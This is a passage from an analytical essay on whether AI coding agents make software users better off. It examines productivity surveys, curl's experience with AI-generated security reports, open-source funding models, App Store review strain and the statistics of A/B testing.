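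Profit is also a poor measure of what users gain. Suppose the salon company and its competitors each save £10,000 a year with coding agents, and competition forces them to cut their prices by the full amount. The company's profit doesn't change, but its customers are £10,000 better off. Profit can also rise while customers lose, as with a feature that makes subscriptions harder to cancel. The unchanged 37% is therefore evidence that few companies have kept a large gain for themselves, but it doesn't show whether their customers gained.

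### Perceived productivity and revenue

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, compared what executives believe about AI with what they report about sales. They surveyed 734 financial executives near the end of 2025 and published the results in May 2026. They asked how much AI had changed revenue, employment and output per worker, and calculated a second estimate of productivity from the first two answers:

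Implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

For 2025, the implied growth in output per worker was about 0.6%, and executives' direct estimates were higher in every sector. The executives expected the implied growth to reach 1.8% in 2026, close to the gain they already perceived in 2025. Baslandze and colleagues conclude that the gap is probably a delay, because better ways of working and quality improvements have not yet reached revenue.

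The delay is plausible, but the evidence for it is partly circular because the same executives reported the perceived gain and made the forecast. Executives who believe AI already helps will likely expect financial gains to follow. The researchers mention optimism as a limitation of survey data. The perceived gain could also be wrong, as it was in METR's 2025 trial.

A simpler explanation for the small effect on revenue is that most companies spend little on AI. The median small firm in the survey expected to spend $357 per employee in 2026, and the median large firm $258, mostly on subscriptions and services. Spending that little may not have a large effect even after firms have had years of practice with AI.

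Firms reported larger gains when they invested in AI mainly to improve products or to reach and serve customers better. Investing mainly to cut labour costs was not consistently linked to gains. Better products and service would benefit customers, but reaching them more effectively may only mean better advertising. Baslandze and colleagues also note that their measure can increase because firms raise prices further above cost, which would leave customers worse off.

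### The productivity J-curve

DORA predicts a J-curve for software teams, but the idea applies to new technologies more generally. Part of the dip can occur because a firm's accounts omit some of what its staff produce. Suppose ten employees bring in £1 million a year. Two of them then spend a year setting up agents, rewriting tests and training the others, and revenue falls to £800,000. Measured productivity drops by 20%, although the two employees have made something valuable. The next year all ten return to their usual work and bring in £1.1 million. Measured productivity rises by 37.5%, but is only 10% higher than at the start.

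The dip can also be a real loss, because people make mistakes with unfamiliar tools and abandon methods that used to work. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found evidence of this in American manufacturing, using Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021. They measured each plant's AI use in tasks such as quality control and sales forecasting. A plant whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour, equipment and materials used.

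McElheran and colleagues also estimated the effect on plants that adopted AI only because their staff had the skills. Those plants lost about 44%, though they warn that this does not represent plants well prepared for AI. Plants that used AI had more half-finished goods, invested more in robots and employed fewer people in the short term, all signs of a disrupted production process. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss came from dropping management practices that had worked well.

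Early adopters later grew faster. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use went with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. But this covers only surviving businesses. If ten plants of equal size adopt AI, and two close while the other eight increase output by 10%, the survivors look successful even though the group's total output has fallen by 12%. McElheran and colleagues also didn't know when each business adopted AI, so they couldn't determine when losses turned into gains.

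The study supports the idea that a dip can be real and temporary, but it offers little guidance on how long one would last with coding agents. It looked at factories using AI such as machine vision, before language models were common. A factory has to rearrange machinery, while a software company can change its tools in a day, although changing how it reviews and releases code takes much longer.

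### How to tell a delay from a lack of benefit

Any disappointing result can be attributed to the J-curve unless someone predicts when the improvement should come. The best test is to group companies by the year they adopted coding agents and follow each group, including the companies that close or give up the tools. If the benefit is delayed, companies that adopted in 2025 should show gains by 2027 that new adopters do not yet have, and the new adopters should later follow the same path. If there is no benefit, results should stay flat in every group.

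A single yearly total can't show this, because new adopters in the dip may cancel out the gains of earlier ones. This could partly explain McKinsey's unchanged 37%. That explanation becomes less convincing as adoption levels off, and nearly nine in ten respondents already work for companies that use AI regularly. Coding agents are more recent, and only about two in ten companies use them widely. McKinsey surveyed 552 of the same respondents in both 2025 and 2026. Their answers about profit, sorted by how long their companies have used agents, would be more informative than the totals.

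If revenue is only delayed, the gap that Baslandze and colleagues found should also close. The executives they surveyed forecast a 1.8% gain for 2026, so repeating the survey could soon test this. If the executives again report a small gain and expect a larger one the next year, the case for a delay will be much weaker. The intermediate steps should improve before revenue does. Chen and Stratton's estimate of finished tasks rose between the two versions of their paper, which fits a delay so far.

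Even if revenue never rose, customers might still have benefited, because they could be getting better software at the same price. Only data about the customers could show whether they were.

### Coding assistants in the UK civil service

Public services have no profits to examine, and people usually can't choose a competitor, so citizens' gains have to be measured directly. Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025) describes a UK government test of coding assistants that ran from November 2024 to February 2025. More than 1,000 technical staff in about 50 organisations used GitHub Copilot or Google's Gemini Code Assist. They reported saving an average of 56 minutes per working day, which the government converted into 28 working days a year.

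Markson (2025), in *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*, lists the limitations that the trial's report acknowledged. The organisers did not track individuals from one survey to the next, Christmas interrupted the trial, and participants may have been too optimistic. Their estimates for different tasks may also have overlapped, which would count some minutes twice. While 65% said they completed tasks faster, only 39% thought losing the tools would make them less productive.

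The UK government's trial of AI coding assistants did not measure effects on citizens. Government Digital Service's *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025) lists how often staff used the tools, how much of the suggested code they accepted, productivity, time saved and "user satisfaction", where the users were the developers. UK government's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year* nevertheless credits the tools with "helping to improve public services", and mentions healthcare technology as an example. That may be true, but the trial did not collect the information needed to check it, such as whether people filled in forms faster, waited less or received fewer wrong decisions.

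In another government trial, the Department for Business and Trade evaluated Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work such as writing documents. Staff reported small time savings on most tasks, but the department found no evidence that these improved productivity, and colleagues without the tool noticed no improvement either. Staff also spent extra time on some tasks they did only because they had the tool, much like the additional work at Anthropic.

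The coding trial tested assistants that mostly suggested code, so coding agents might now save more time. Whether citizens benefit depends on how developers use the time saved. Thousands of people may be spared a phone call if developers use the 56 minutes to repair an online form that rejects valid addresses, but the reported saving would be the same if they worked on an internal dashboard that nobody reads.

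## Costs that fall on other people

AI can save one person time by making work for someone else. The clearest cases come from open-source projects and app stores, because they accept submissions from strangers, and a submission now takes minutes to send but can still take hours to judge. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for moving data over the internet. Worthless AI-written reports overwhelmed its maintainers in 2025. These had almost stopped by autumn 2026, but by then so many accurate reports were arriving that the maintainers were more overloaded than before.

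### How each producer can gain while the total falls

Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles contain perhaps thirty billion copies of curl. From 2019 the project paid a reward, called a bug bounty, to anyone who reported a real security flaw. The average reward was $1,220, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* and earlier blog posts by Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer. By mid-2025, he reports, each submission occupied three or four maintainers for 30 minutes to three hours apiece.

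Sending a report pays the sender when:

p × R > c

People as a whole gain only when:

p × V > c + e

Here p is the chance that the report is right, R the reward, c the cost of the sender's time, V the value to users of fixing a flaw, and e the cost of the maintainers' time. R is missing from the second line because whoever pays the reward loses what the sender gains.

Suppose everyone's time is worth $50 an hour and maintainers spend 3.5 hours on each report. Without AI, a researcher needs eight hours to write a convincing report, at a cost of $400, so sending it is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is about a third or more. With AI, the report takes ten minutes and costs about $8, so a 0.7% chance is enough. At those odds, the maintainers would spend about 510 hours on 146 reports to find one flaw, and fixing it would have to be worth about $27,000 to users to justify the researchers'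 and maintainers' time. Fixing some flaws in curl is worth far more than that, but most are minor. The maintainers rated only three of the 73 flaws found through the bounty by late 2024 as highly severe.

Nobody in this example has to be dishonest. Stenberg thought many senders of bad reports sincerely believed they were helping.

Stenberg explains that maintainers can dismiss a terrible report within minutes but need far longer to disprove a long, well-argued one that is wrong. Language models are good at producing long, wrong reports like these. Before language models, a report that discussed curl's code fluently usually came from someone who had read the code.

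### Security reports at curl, 2024 to 2026

| Period | Reports to curl | Share that were real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | 477 in total | 15.4% |
| First half of 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% |
| Spring 2026 | more than 1 a day | 15–16% |

In a May 2025 post reproduced in Willison (2025), Stenberg wrote that curl had not yet received a valid security report made with AI help. He began banning people as soon as they sent "AI slop" and asking everyone who submitted a report whether they had used AI. By July, slop made up about a fifth of submissions. Some of the seven people on the security team had only about three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could use up all their curl time for the week.

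Curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Obvious slop was still less frequent in March than before the bounty ended, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] March 20, 2026*. By April, nearly every report involved AI and most were very good, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities had returned to its level before the slop, and the share that identified ordinary bugs was higher than before.

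Better reports made the maintainers' work harder, because they could no longer discard most reports. In 2025, a report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each. At that rate, one report a day takes 1.5 to 12 person-hours. In *The pressure*, from May, Stenberg writes that he spends almost all his time on security reports and that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time.

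Curl's users have gained from this. By late November 2026, the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. Before the surge, they confirmed about twelve a year. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's new scanner for open-source code to find the first high-severity flaw in curl since 2023. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could have run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced an early release to fix that flaw and 21 others.

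However, the number of vulnerabilities is only a proxy for safety. In November the same scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the remaining report suggested a fix that would have created the weakness it warned about. Stenberg adds that AI tends to find problems no user has run into, often through combinations of settings that nobody would choose. Fixing those takes maintainers' time and gives users almost no benefit.

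Curl's experience in 2025 was unusual. HackerOne, the platform that handled curl's reports, found that report volume at other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly. The more recent increase in good reports is more widespread. When Stenberg asked about it on social media, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they had noticed it too. He calls the poll unscientific, and overwhelmed people are more likely to answer such a question.

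### Which defences have worked

Automated screening has the best record. Curl runs about 200 automatic checks on every pull request, and its maintainers needn't look at one until it passes. Stenberg said in January 2026 that AI slop had not been a problem in curl's pull requests, though it had been in other projects'. Security reports are harder to screen because a computer can't test a written argument the way it tests code. This may be changing, since AI-written reports now often include a small program that demonstrates the fault. Such a program shows that the software misbehaves, but someone still has to decide whether the fault could cause harm.

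Reputation systems did little to stop useless reports. HackerOne lowers a reporter's score after a useless report, but anyone with a bad score can open a new account, which is also why bans fail.

The effect of ending the rewards is less clear. Slop declined afterwards, as the formula predicts when R falls to zero, but curl also changed platforms for a month and AI models were improving. Stenberg suspects that money was a large part of the problem, yet Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports and had no surge. The total number of reports soon rose well above its 2025 level without any reward, so money was clearly not the only motive.

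People often suggest a fee, refundable if the report is right. In the earlier example, a $50 fee would raise the chance at which sending a report pays from 0.7% to about 4.6%:

p > (c + F) ÷ (R + F) = 58 ÷ 1,270

Stenberg decided against charging a fee for reports because handling international payments and disputes would create more work, and the fee would deter people with real findings. Curl has not tried one. A fee would also not address the work created by accurate reports, which are now the main burden.

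The curl maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for July 2026 (Stenberg, *curl summer of bliss*, 2026). Within days they felt relieved and went back to reviewing features that had been waiting. They had feared a flood of reports on reopening, but Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026* counts seven in the first week, one of them a real but minor flaw. He knows of no attack that exploited the pause, though he says it is too early to be sure. He also sits on the security teams of other projects, which did not pause and kept receiving reports.

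Since 26 October, curl has handled all but the most serious reports in public so that outsiders can help assess them. This gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a minor flaw before the fix ships, and it is too early to know whether enough people will help. More paid staff would address the shortage directly, but no new company signed a support contract during the July pause.

### A model of open source without visitors

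Agents may also harm open-source projects without sending them anything. Most modern programs rely on packages that other people wrote and often give away. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* that agents make packages easier to use but cut the packages' makers off from their users.

Suppose a programmer gives away a calendar package and earns a living from a paid version advertised on its instruction pages. The salon company's developer would once have read those pages and might have bought the paid version. Now an agent installs the free package, and the developer may never learn the package's name. Other package makers gain a reputation, job offers or consulting work from their users, and these also depend on someone noticing who made the package.

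In the model, a developer pays to build a project before knowing how good it will be. The developer then shares it if the expected reward covers the cost of packaging and maintaining it. Users choose the package that suits them best and decide whether to use it directly or through an agent. Existing packages make new ones cheaper to build, so a loss of packages feeds on itself. Koren and colleagues then assume that the reward per user falls in proportion to direct use:

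Reward per user = original reward × (1 − v)

Here v is the share of use that goes through agents. In the long run, the benefit to users changes by this factor:

(1 − v)^[(1/σ − 1/θ) × (1 + β/(γ − β))]

In this model, σ (1.5) measures how easily users swap one package for another, and θ (3) how easily they switch between direct use and agents. β (1/3) is the weight of existing software in producing new software, and a lower γ (3) means that quality varies more between projects. With these values, which Koren and colleagues prefer, and 70% of use going through agents, their formulas give:

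| Change compared with no agents | Only developers use agents | Users do too, and rewards fall |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Packages shared | no change | −70% |
| Average quality | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

The middle column shows their short run, in which AI makes development cheaper and users still visit the projects. In the long run, agents make each package about 49% more useful, but 70% of packages disappear, so fewer people find one that suits them, which cuts the benefit by 55%. Quality also falls slightly, and users end up with about 64% of the benefit they had before (1.49 × 0.45 × 0.95).

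### The assumption about rewards

The result depends mainly on the assumption that developers' rewards fall as direct use falls. Koren and colleagues calculate that, with 70% of use going through agents, the average reward per user could fall by only about 11% before developers started fewer projects than they would without AI. To avoid that, someone who uses a package through an agent would have to bring its maker at least 84% of the reward that a direct user brings.

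Some evidence supports the assumption. Tailwind, a popular package for styling web pages, has more downloads than ever, but its creator says traffic to its documentation has fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. Activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's launch.

Tailwind is probably an extreme case, because its income depended on visitors. Koren and colleagues cite a survey estimating that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly through their employees' time. A company that pays staff to maintain a package it needs has no reason to stop just because agents also use it. Curl is also unlike Tailwind, because most of its users have never heard of it and support contracts pay for several people's work on it. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that hidden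 infrastructure and visible applications may fare differently, but packages in their model differ only in quality.

They also hold the number of users fixed, which may matter as much. If easier software production brings in many more people who need packages, a smaller share of direct users could still be a large number. In their formulas, total use would have to roughly triple to offset a fall in direct use to 30% (0.89 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3). The result also depends on θ, which they took from experiments with early AI tools. If agents made packages about 2.2 times as useful instead of 1.5 times, with the same 70% share, users would be as well off as before despite the lost rewards.

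Agents might also replace some of the missing packages by writing the code themselves, but someone would still have to maintain that code. In November 2026 somebody published a rewrite of curl in another programming language, reportedly made with AI agents for $8,600 in a little over three weeks. Stenberg points out that the agents could rely on curl's documentation and thousands of its tests. During the same weeks, curl's maintainers fixed about 200 bugs, none of which the rewrite had corrected.

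Koren and colleagues want to fund maintainers without slowing the adoption of AI. They propose that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers according to use, much as music streaming services pay artists, and they note that agents can already record which packages they install. They also suggest grants and company sponsorship. Revenue sharing would directly address the problem in their model, but they report no trial of it, and paying for every installation would tempt people to have agents install packages they don't need.

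Gallagher and Dimmendaal found that, so far, developers are creating more Python packages than before. That doesn't refute a long-run prediction, since maintainers may take years to give up, and many of the new packages may have no users.

### Copilot and familiar packages

*Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software* (Batikas, 2026) measured which packages developers build on. GitHub Copilot fully supported Python but not R, a language for statistics. In October 2021 GitHub opened Copilot to more code editors, and the number of people with access rose from under 5,000 to about 100,000 in a month. Batikas followed 1,351 packages available in both languages over 36 months and compared the changes in Python with those in R.

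After October 2021, new Python projects relied more heavily on packages that were already popular. To express the size of the change, Batikas used the effective number of packages, which is lower when use is more uneven:

Effective number = e^H, where H = −Σ s × ln(s)

Each s is one package's share of use. Four packages with 25% each have an effective number of 4. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, the effective number is about 2.6, although all four still exist. Copilot's arrival lowered H by 0.030, which reduces an effective number of 961 by about 28, or 3%. This does not mean that 28 packages disappeared.

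The likely cause is the AI's preference for widely used packages. Batikas asked models like Copilot to complete real lines of code that load a package, and they suggested the most relied-upon quarter of packages 2.33 times as often. The models showed the same preference in R, but those packages gained extra dependent projects only in Python, where Copilot was available. Developers still tried out a wide range of packages, since stars, copies and contributors did not become more concentrated, but their choices of what to build on narrowed.

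Two checks support the result. Repeating the analysis as if Copilot had opened up a year earlier showed no effect, and comparing two other languages, Rust and Haskell, showed a larger effect. But anything else that affected Python and not R after October 2021 would look like an effect of Copilot, and Python was also the main language of the AI boom. Batikas measured the effect of Copilot's availability rather than its use, and some R programmers used it anyway, which would make the estimate too low.

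The study also covers autocomplete, where a person still decides which packages a project uses. Batikas expects agents to have a larger effect because they choose the packages themselves. That is plausible, but an agent can also search for and compare packages, which autocomplete could not, or write the code itself without using a package.

A 3% fall in effective variety may not hurt users. Popular packages have had more testing, so an inexperienced developer may be safer with them. But makers of new and better packages find it harder to attract their first users, and a flaw in a popular package affects everyone who relies on it at once.

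### Delays and disguised apps in the App Store

In app stores, the work of judging new software falls on paid reviewers. Apple received 9.1 million submissions in 2025, or about 1,040 an hour. *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood* (Burkhardt, 2026) reports that Apple cited over 1,000 an hour at its June 2026 conference. That is about the same as the 2025 average, so it doesn't show how much the reviewers' workload has grown.

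An Apple spokesperson said in an article reprinted by The Star in July 2026 that Apple consistently reviews 90% of submissions within 48 hours. In October, Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026) reported that several small and mid-sized game studios, all anonymous, had in some cases waited several weeks instead of the usual one or two days. The studios had not noticed a similar slowdown at Google Play.

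Both accounts can be true. At the 2025 volume, the remaining 10% would be about 2,500 submissions a day, enough for many developers to have a bad experience. Apple's figure also combines new apps with routine updates. If reviewers approve small updates quickly, new games could be waiting much longer while the overall figure barely changes. The studios' complaints came three months after Apple's statement. Apple has the data to settle the matter by breaking down waiting times by month and type of submission.

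A delay costs an honest developer money and makes users wait longer for a fix. If the salon company corrects an app that sends reminders at three in the morning, each extra week in the queue means another week of complaints from people woken by the reminders.

Some producers disguise the apps they submit. Apple says that in 2025 it removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as something harmless, such as a puzzle or a calculator, and then changed to commit fraud. It also rejected over 22,000 submissions with hidden features. heise online's *Apple on App Store fraud numbers* adds that 443,000 submissions had privacy problems. Disguised apps can also harm people who never install them. In October 2026, Apple tightened its rules against apps that use such tricks to sell tools for making sexual images of people without their consent, according to AppleInsider's *Generative AI porn apps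 targeted in App Review Guidelines update* (2026).

These figures don't show how many of the apps involved AI-written code, and people made fraudulent apps long before coding agents existed. The figures also include only what Apple caught. Estimating how much Apple missed would require closely inspecting a random sample of approved apps.

Vibe coding apps are especially hard to review because someone can use an approved app on their phone to build and run a new program that no reviewer has seen. Apple began blocking updates to some popular vibe coding apps. *apple shares app store safety stats* (2026) summarises a report by The Information that in May 2026 Apple was designing a way to allow such apps while keeping its security and privacy standards. Blocking them protects people from unreviewed code, but it also stops people making harmless tools for themselves. The risk is much smaller when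 the program runs only on its maker's phone and can't reach other people's data.

Apple uses AI to compare new apps with existing ones and flag suspicious updates, and people then make the decisions. Hardy (2026) reports in *Apple clears the clutter out of the App Store* that Apple also moved to remove low-value apps in June 2026. These measures fit the problem, because computers can detect copies and sudden changes, but Apple has published no figures on how many bad apps they miss or how many good ones they delay. Fees don't seem to filter out much, because Apple charges developers $99 a year however many apps they submit. Someone who releases fifty in a year pays about $2 for each.

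### Deceptive software

Cheaper code also makes it cheaper to produce software meant to deceive people or take their money. If a fake app costs $5,000 to make and takes $20 from each victim, its maker needs 250 victims to break even. If it costs $100, the maker needs only five, so schemes aimed at small groups, such as the customers of one local business, can become profitable.

The $20 cancels out in the calculation of net social benefit, as any payment does. The remaining losses are the victim's time and distress, the cost of making the fake app, and the work of everyone who guards against it. Honest developers also lose if people become afraid to install software from small companies. Some ways of extracting money from users are legal, such as subscriptions that are easy to start and tedious to cancel, and faster coding makes it easier to test which design keeps people paying longest.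 Counts of releases, downloads and revenue don't distinguish successful deceptions from useful products.

Defenders can use the same tools, and up-to-date copies of curl no longer contain the vulnerabilities its maintainers fixed in 2026. But Stenberg points out that attackers can search for flaws just as easily, and that updating every copy usually takes even longer than fixing the code. In 2026, a large US power infrastructure company asked him to update an old copy of curl's library that its scanner had found on a Windows computer. He couldn't, because another program had installed it and only that program's maker could safely replace it.

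## What evidence would show that users are better off

The most convincing evidence would come from a trial that gave AI coding tools to randomly chosen software teams and then followed the teams' users for a year or more. Nobody appears to have published one. But companies have run many thousands of experiments on single changes to their products, and most of them did not help. Extra changes to a mature product are therefore worth little on average unless the company also finds out which ones work.

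### How often a change to a product helps

In a controlled experiment, or A/B test, a company gives a changed version of its product to one random group of users and the existing version to another, then compares the results. The salon company could switch on text-message reminders for half of its salons and count missed appointments in both halves.

*Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) reports that only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure their teams had hoped to improve. About a third made no clear difference, and about a third made the measure worse. All of the ideas had passed internal review. More than 200 people also competed for a prize by predicting the results of eight tests. None got six or more right, and they averaged 2.3, slightly fewer than they would have got by picking at random among the three possible results.

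Other companies report lower success rates. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, list 15% for Microsoft's search engine Bing, 10% for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for Airbnb's search. They treat these as rough figures because companies define success differently. Teams may also test mainly the ideas they doubt, which would make ideas in general look worse than they are. Kohavi and colleagues think this bias is small, because Amazon commonly tested every new feature and still found that fewer than half succeeded.

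### Why speed alone adds nothing

Suppose a third of changes give users one unit of benefit, a third do nothing, and a third do one unit of harm:

Value per change, shipping everything = (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) + (1/3 × −1) = 0

Value per change, testing and keeping the winners = 1/3 × 1 = 1/3

A company that ships every change untested gains nothing from 30 changes a year, and it still gains nothing if AI lets it make 120. A company that tests every change gains four times as much from 120 changes as from 30. But if it has enough users to test only 30 and ships the other 90 untested, it gains no more than before.

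| Changes a year | Ships everything | Tests all, keeps the winners | Tests 30, ships the rest untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 units | 10 units | 10 units |
| 120 | 0 units | 40 units | 10 units |

So testing, like review and release, may be a weak link. The example makes the company that ships everything look better than it should, because it leaves out the cost of building and maintaining changes that do nothing.

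The zero depends on good and bad changes being equally large, which is close to what large companies find. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 1,500 experiments at Bing. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, which Bing infers from their behaviour. The average tested idea changed it by 0.001%. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) reports that the effects of tested ideas at Netflix also centre on roughly zero.

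Bing and Netflix had been improving their products for years, so the easy gains were gone. Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying their results to smaller or newer products. The salon company's first reminder feature probably helps far more than another adjustment to Bing's results page, and a first reporting tool for Ford's friend at the immigration nonprofit would replace hours of clicking. The experiments are a good reason to doubt that extra changes to a polished product help its users, but they are weak evidence about programs for people who had none.

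### Running out of users to test on

Small effects take a lot of users to detect. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer give a standard rule for the number needed in each group:

n = 16σ² ÷ δ²

Here δ is the smallest change the company wants to detect and σ² is the variance, a measure of how much users differ from one another. With this many users, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size δ. That chance is called its power. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as completing a task, σ² is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of users who succeed. To detect a rise from 80% to 81%:

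n = 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01² = 25,600 users in each group

The salon company has 2,000 customers, so it can put 1,000 in each group. By the same rule, it could reliably detect only a rise of about five points, from 80% to 85%. It would miss most of the improvements that a company like Microsoft looks for, and most of the harm too.

Even the largest companies, including Google, Meta and Spotify, have said they have too few users for their experiments. In 2024, 58 teams ran 520 experiments on the home screen of Spotify's mobile app, and Spotify's *Beyond Winning* (September 2025) says the company still struggles to test all its ideas.

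Splitting the same users among more tests makes each test less reliable. Suppose AI lets a company try four times as many ideas, with a quarter of the users in each test. The power of each test falls from 80% to about 29%. Some apparent winners are flukes, and their share depends on the power:

Share of false winners = 0.025 × (1 − s) ÷ [0.025 × (1 − s) + power × s]

With a success rate of 10%, as at Booking.com, weak tests raise the share of false winners from 22% to 44%. They also exaggerate the gains they do find. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer discuss a published test in which a new web page appeared to raise sales or sign-ups by 337%, with about 80 visitors in each group. The test would have needed about 41,600 visitors in each group to detect a 10% improvement.

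### When many small tests pay

Smaller tests can still be the better choice if a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. Suppose a company has 51,200 users for testing and 25 ideas, one of which raises task success by five points while the others do nothing. It can run one large test that would detect a one-point change, or 25 small tests that would each detect a five-point change. The large test has a 4% chance of including the good idea, so its average gain is 0.2 points. The small tests cover all 25 ideas and have an 80% chance of detecting the good one, so their average gain is 4 points.

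Azevedo and colleagues show that a few large tests are best if most of the gain comes from ordinary ideas, while many small tests are best if it comes from rare, unpredictable successes. Bing's results fit the second case. The top 2% of ideas accounted for 74.8% of its past gains, according to Marketing BS's *The inequality of A/B testing*. A later paper, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019), reports similar outliers at Facebook and eBay.

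The strongest support that product experiments give the optimists is evidence that testing more ideas would increase total gains. The average idea at Bing was worth nothing, yet testing 20% more ideas on smaller groups of users would have raised the total gain by almost 20%. Sudijono and colleagues similarly calculate that Netflix should run far more tests than it does, even without extreme outliers. If coding agents make unlikely ideas easier to build, users could benefit a great deal from the few that work, much as listeners gained from songs that record labels would once have turned down.

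Both calculations initially assume that tests are free. Sudijono and colleagues say that costs complicate the advice, and each extra version needs review and monitoring. The ideas must also stay as varied as before. An agent that proposes 100 sensible variations on the same button would add many tests but probably no outliers.

### Win rates since AI coding spread

The obvious check is whether the share of changes that win in experiments has risen or fallen since developers began using agents. We can't tell from public data yet. *When AI writes the code, who decides what ships?* (Rydberg, 2026) reports that 96% of Spotify's engineers code with AI, that they open 60% more pull requests than before, and that about 12% of the company's experiments win. But *Beyond Winning* had already reported the 12% figure nine months earlier, for the two parts of the company that run about 80% of the experiments.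 Spotify has not published a comparable figure from before its engineers used agents.

Rydberg also says that Spotify rolls back 42% of experiments after they worsen something it wants to protect, such as app stability. If these changes did as much harm as the 12% that won did good, shipping everything would leave users worse off by an average of 0.30 units per change. But in one passage of Rydberg's *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* (2026), the 42% also includes changes that merely failed to improve their target, so the share that did harm is unclear. Rydberg manages the testing product that Spotify sells to other companies, so he has a reason to stress how often untested changes go wrong.

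In one hypothetical example, a team that used to ship ten features a quarter now ships 40, and half of its features improve the product in both cases. The number that make the product worse rises from about five to about 20, but so does the number that improve it. Whether users are better off therefore depends on the sizes of the gains and losses, which the example doesn't include. The example also counts every feature that fails to help as harmful.

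According to Optimizely's *The agentic AI experimentation report*, teams that use its AI agents to plan and build tests created 79% more experiments but finished only 2% more, which looks a lot like the gap between commits and releases. Their win rate was 9% higher. Optimizely sells the agents, and it doesn't describe the comparison group or say whether the 9% is relative or in percentage points. If it is relative, these teams had about 12% more winning experiments (1.024 × 1.093).

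The number of winning ideas can rise while their share falls, as probably happened with new apps, so a lower win rate would not show that AI had made things worse. To settle the question, a company would need to publish, for each year starting well before 2025, how many ideas it tested, how many won, and how much the winners helped.

### Tests that measure the company's gain

A change wins if it improves the company's chosen measure, but users may not share the company's aims. Microsoft once tested moving the advertisement on its video site from before the first video to after it. Over the next six weeks, users who got the new version returned about 2% more often, which suggests they liked it better. But Microsoft showed less than half as many advertisements, and the extra visits didn't make up for the lost income.

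A company's interests and its users' interests can also coincide. When Microsoft tested adding three shopping offers to its MSN home page, clicks on the page fell by 0.35%. The company valued the lost clicks at more than the offers would have earned, so it dropped the idea. Whether a company keeps a change that annoys users therefore depends on how much it thinks the annoyance costs it. These tests also leave out people who don't use the product, such as those whose contact details leak from a user's address book.

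Product experiments also compare two versions of the same program. Measuring how AI affects users requires comparing programs whose developers have AI tools with programs whose developers have fewer or none.

### Giving AI tools to randomly chosen teams

In a randomized trial, researchers would recruit several hundred product teams and agree on a list of tasks that each product's users try to complete. They would measure how often users succeed, then give coding agents to a random half of the teams and measure again after a year. Any difference between the two groups would reflect the combined effect of everything the agents changed, including extra features, quicker fixes, new bugs, and changes that reviewers had no time to check, so researchers wouldn't need to know which lines of code AI had written.

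The number of products matters more than the number of users. People who use the same program share its faults, so a thousand users of one program provide much less information than a thousand users of a thousand programs. Statisticians express this with the within-product correlation, ρ, which is the share of all variation in success that comes from differences between products. With m users measured per product:

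Products per group = n × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ] ÷ m

To detect a rise from 80% to 81% with 1,000 users per product and a correlation of 0.01:

25,600 × [1 + 999 × 0.01] ÷ 1,000 ≈ 281 products per group

Adding users would barely help, since even a million per product would only reduce the number of products needed to 256 per group. The correlation between users of the same product matters far more. At 0.01, products' success rates typically differ from the average by about four percentage points, which seems optimistic for programs as different as a booking system and a photo editor. If they typically differed by ten points, the trial would need about 1,620 products per group.

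| Rise in task success to detect | Products per group (correlation 0.01) |
|---|---|
| 80% to 81% | 281 |
| 80% to 82% | 70 |
| 80% to 85% | 11 |

The last row is too optimistic because the rule becomes unreliable with so few products. Still, a trial that only had to detect a large benefit would be quite feasible. Researchers can also compare each product with its own earlier record, which removes much of the lasting difference between products. Rydberg says that adjusting for users' earlier behaviour can halve the number of users an ordinary test needs. A similar saving here would cut the 281 products to about 140.

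Control teams that use AI anyway would be a bigger problem. Suppose 90% of the teams with agents use them, and so do 50% of the teams without. The trial would then measure only 40% of the true effect, and detecting it would take 6.25 times as many products, or about 1,760 per group. Banning AI in the control group would drive people away, as METR found when developers refused to work without AI. Researchers could instead randomise something teams would want, such as earlier access to a stronger agent or more paid reviewers. That would answer a narrower question, but one that would help a company decide what to buy.

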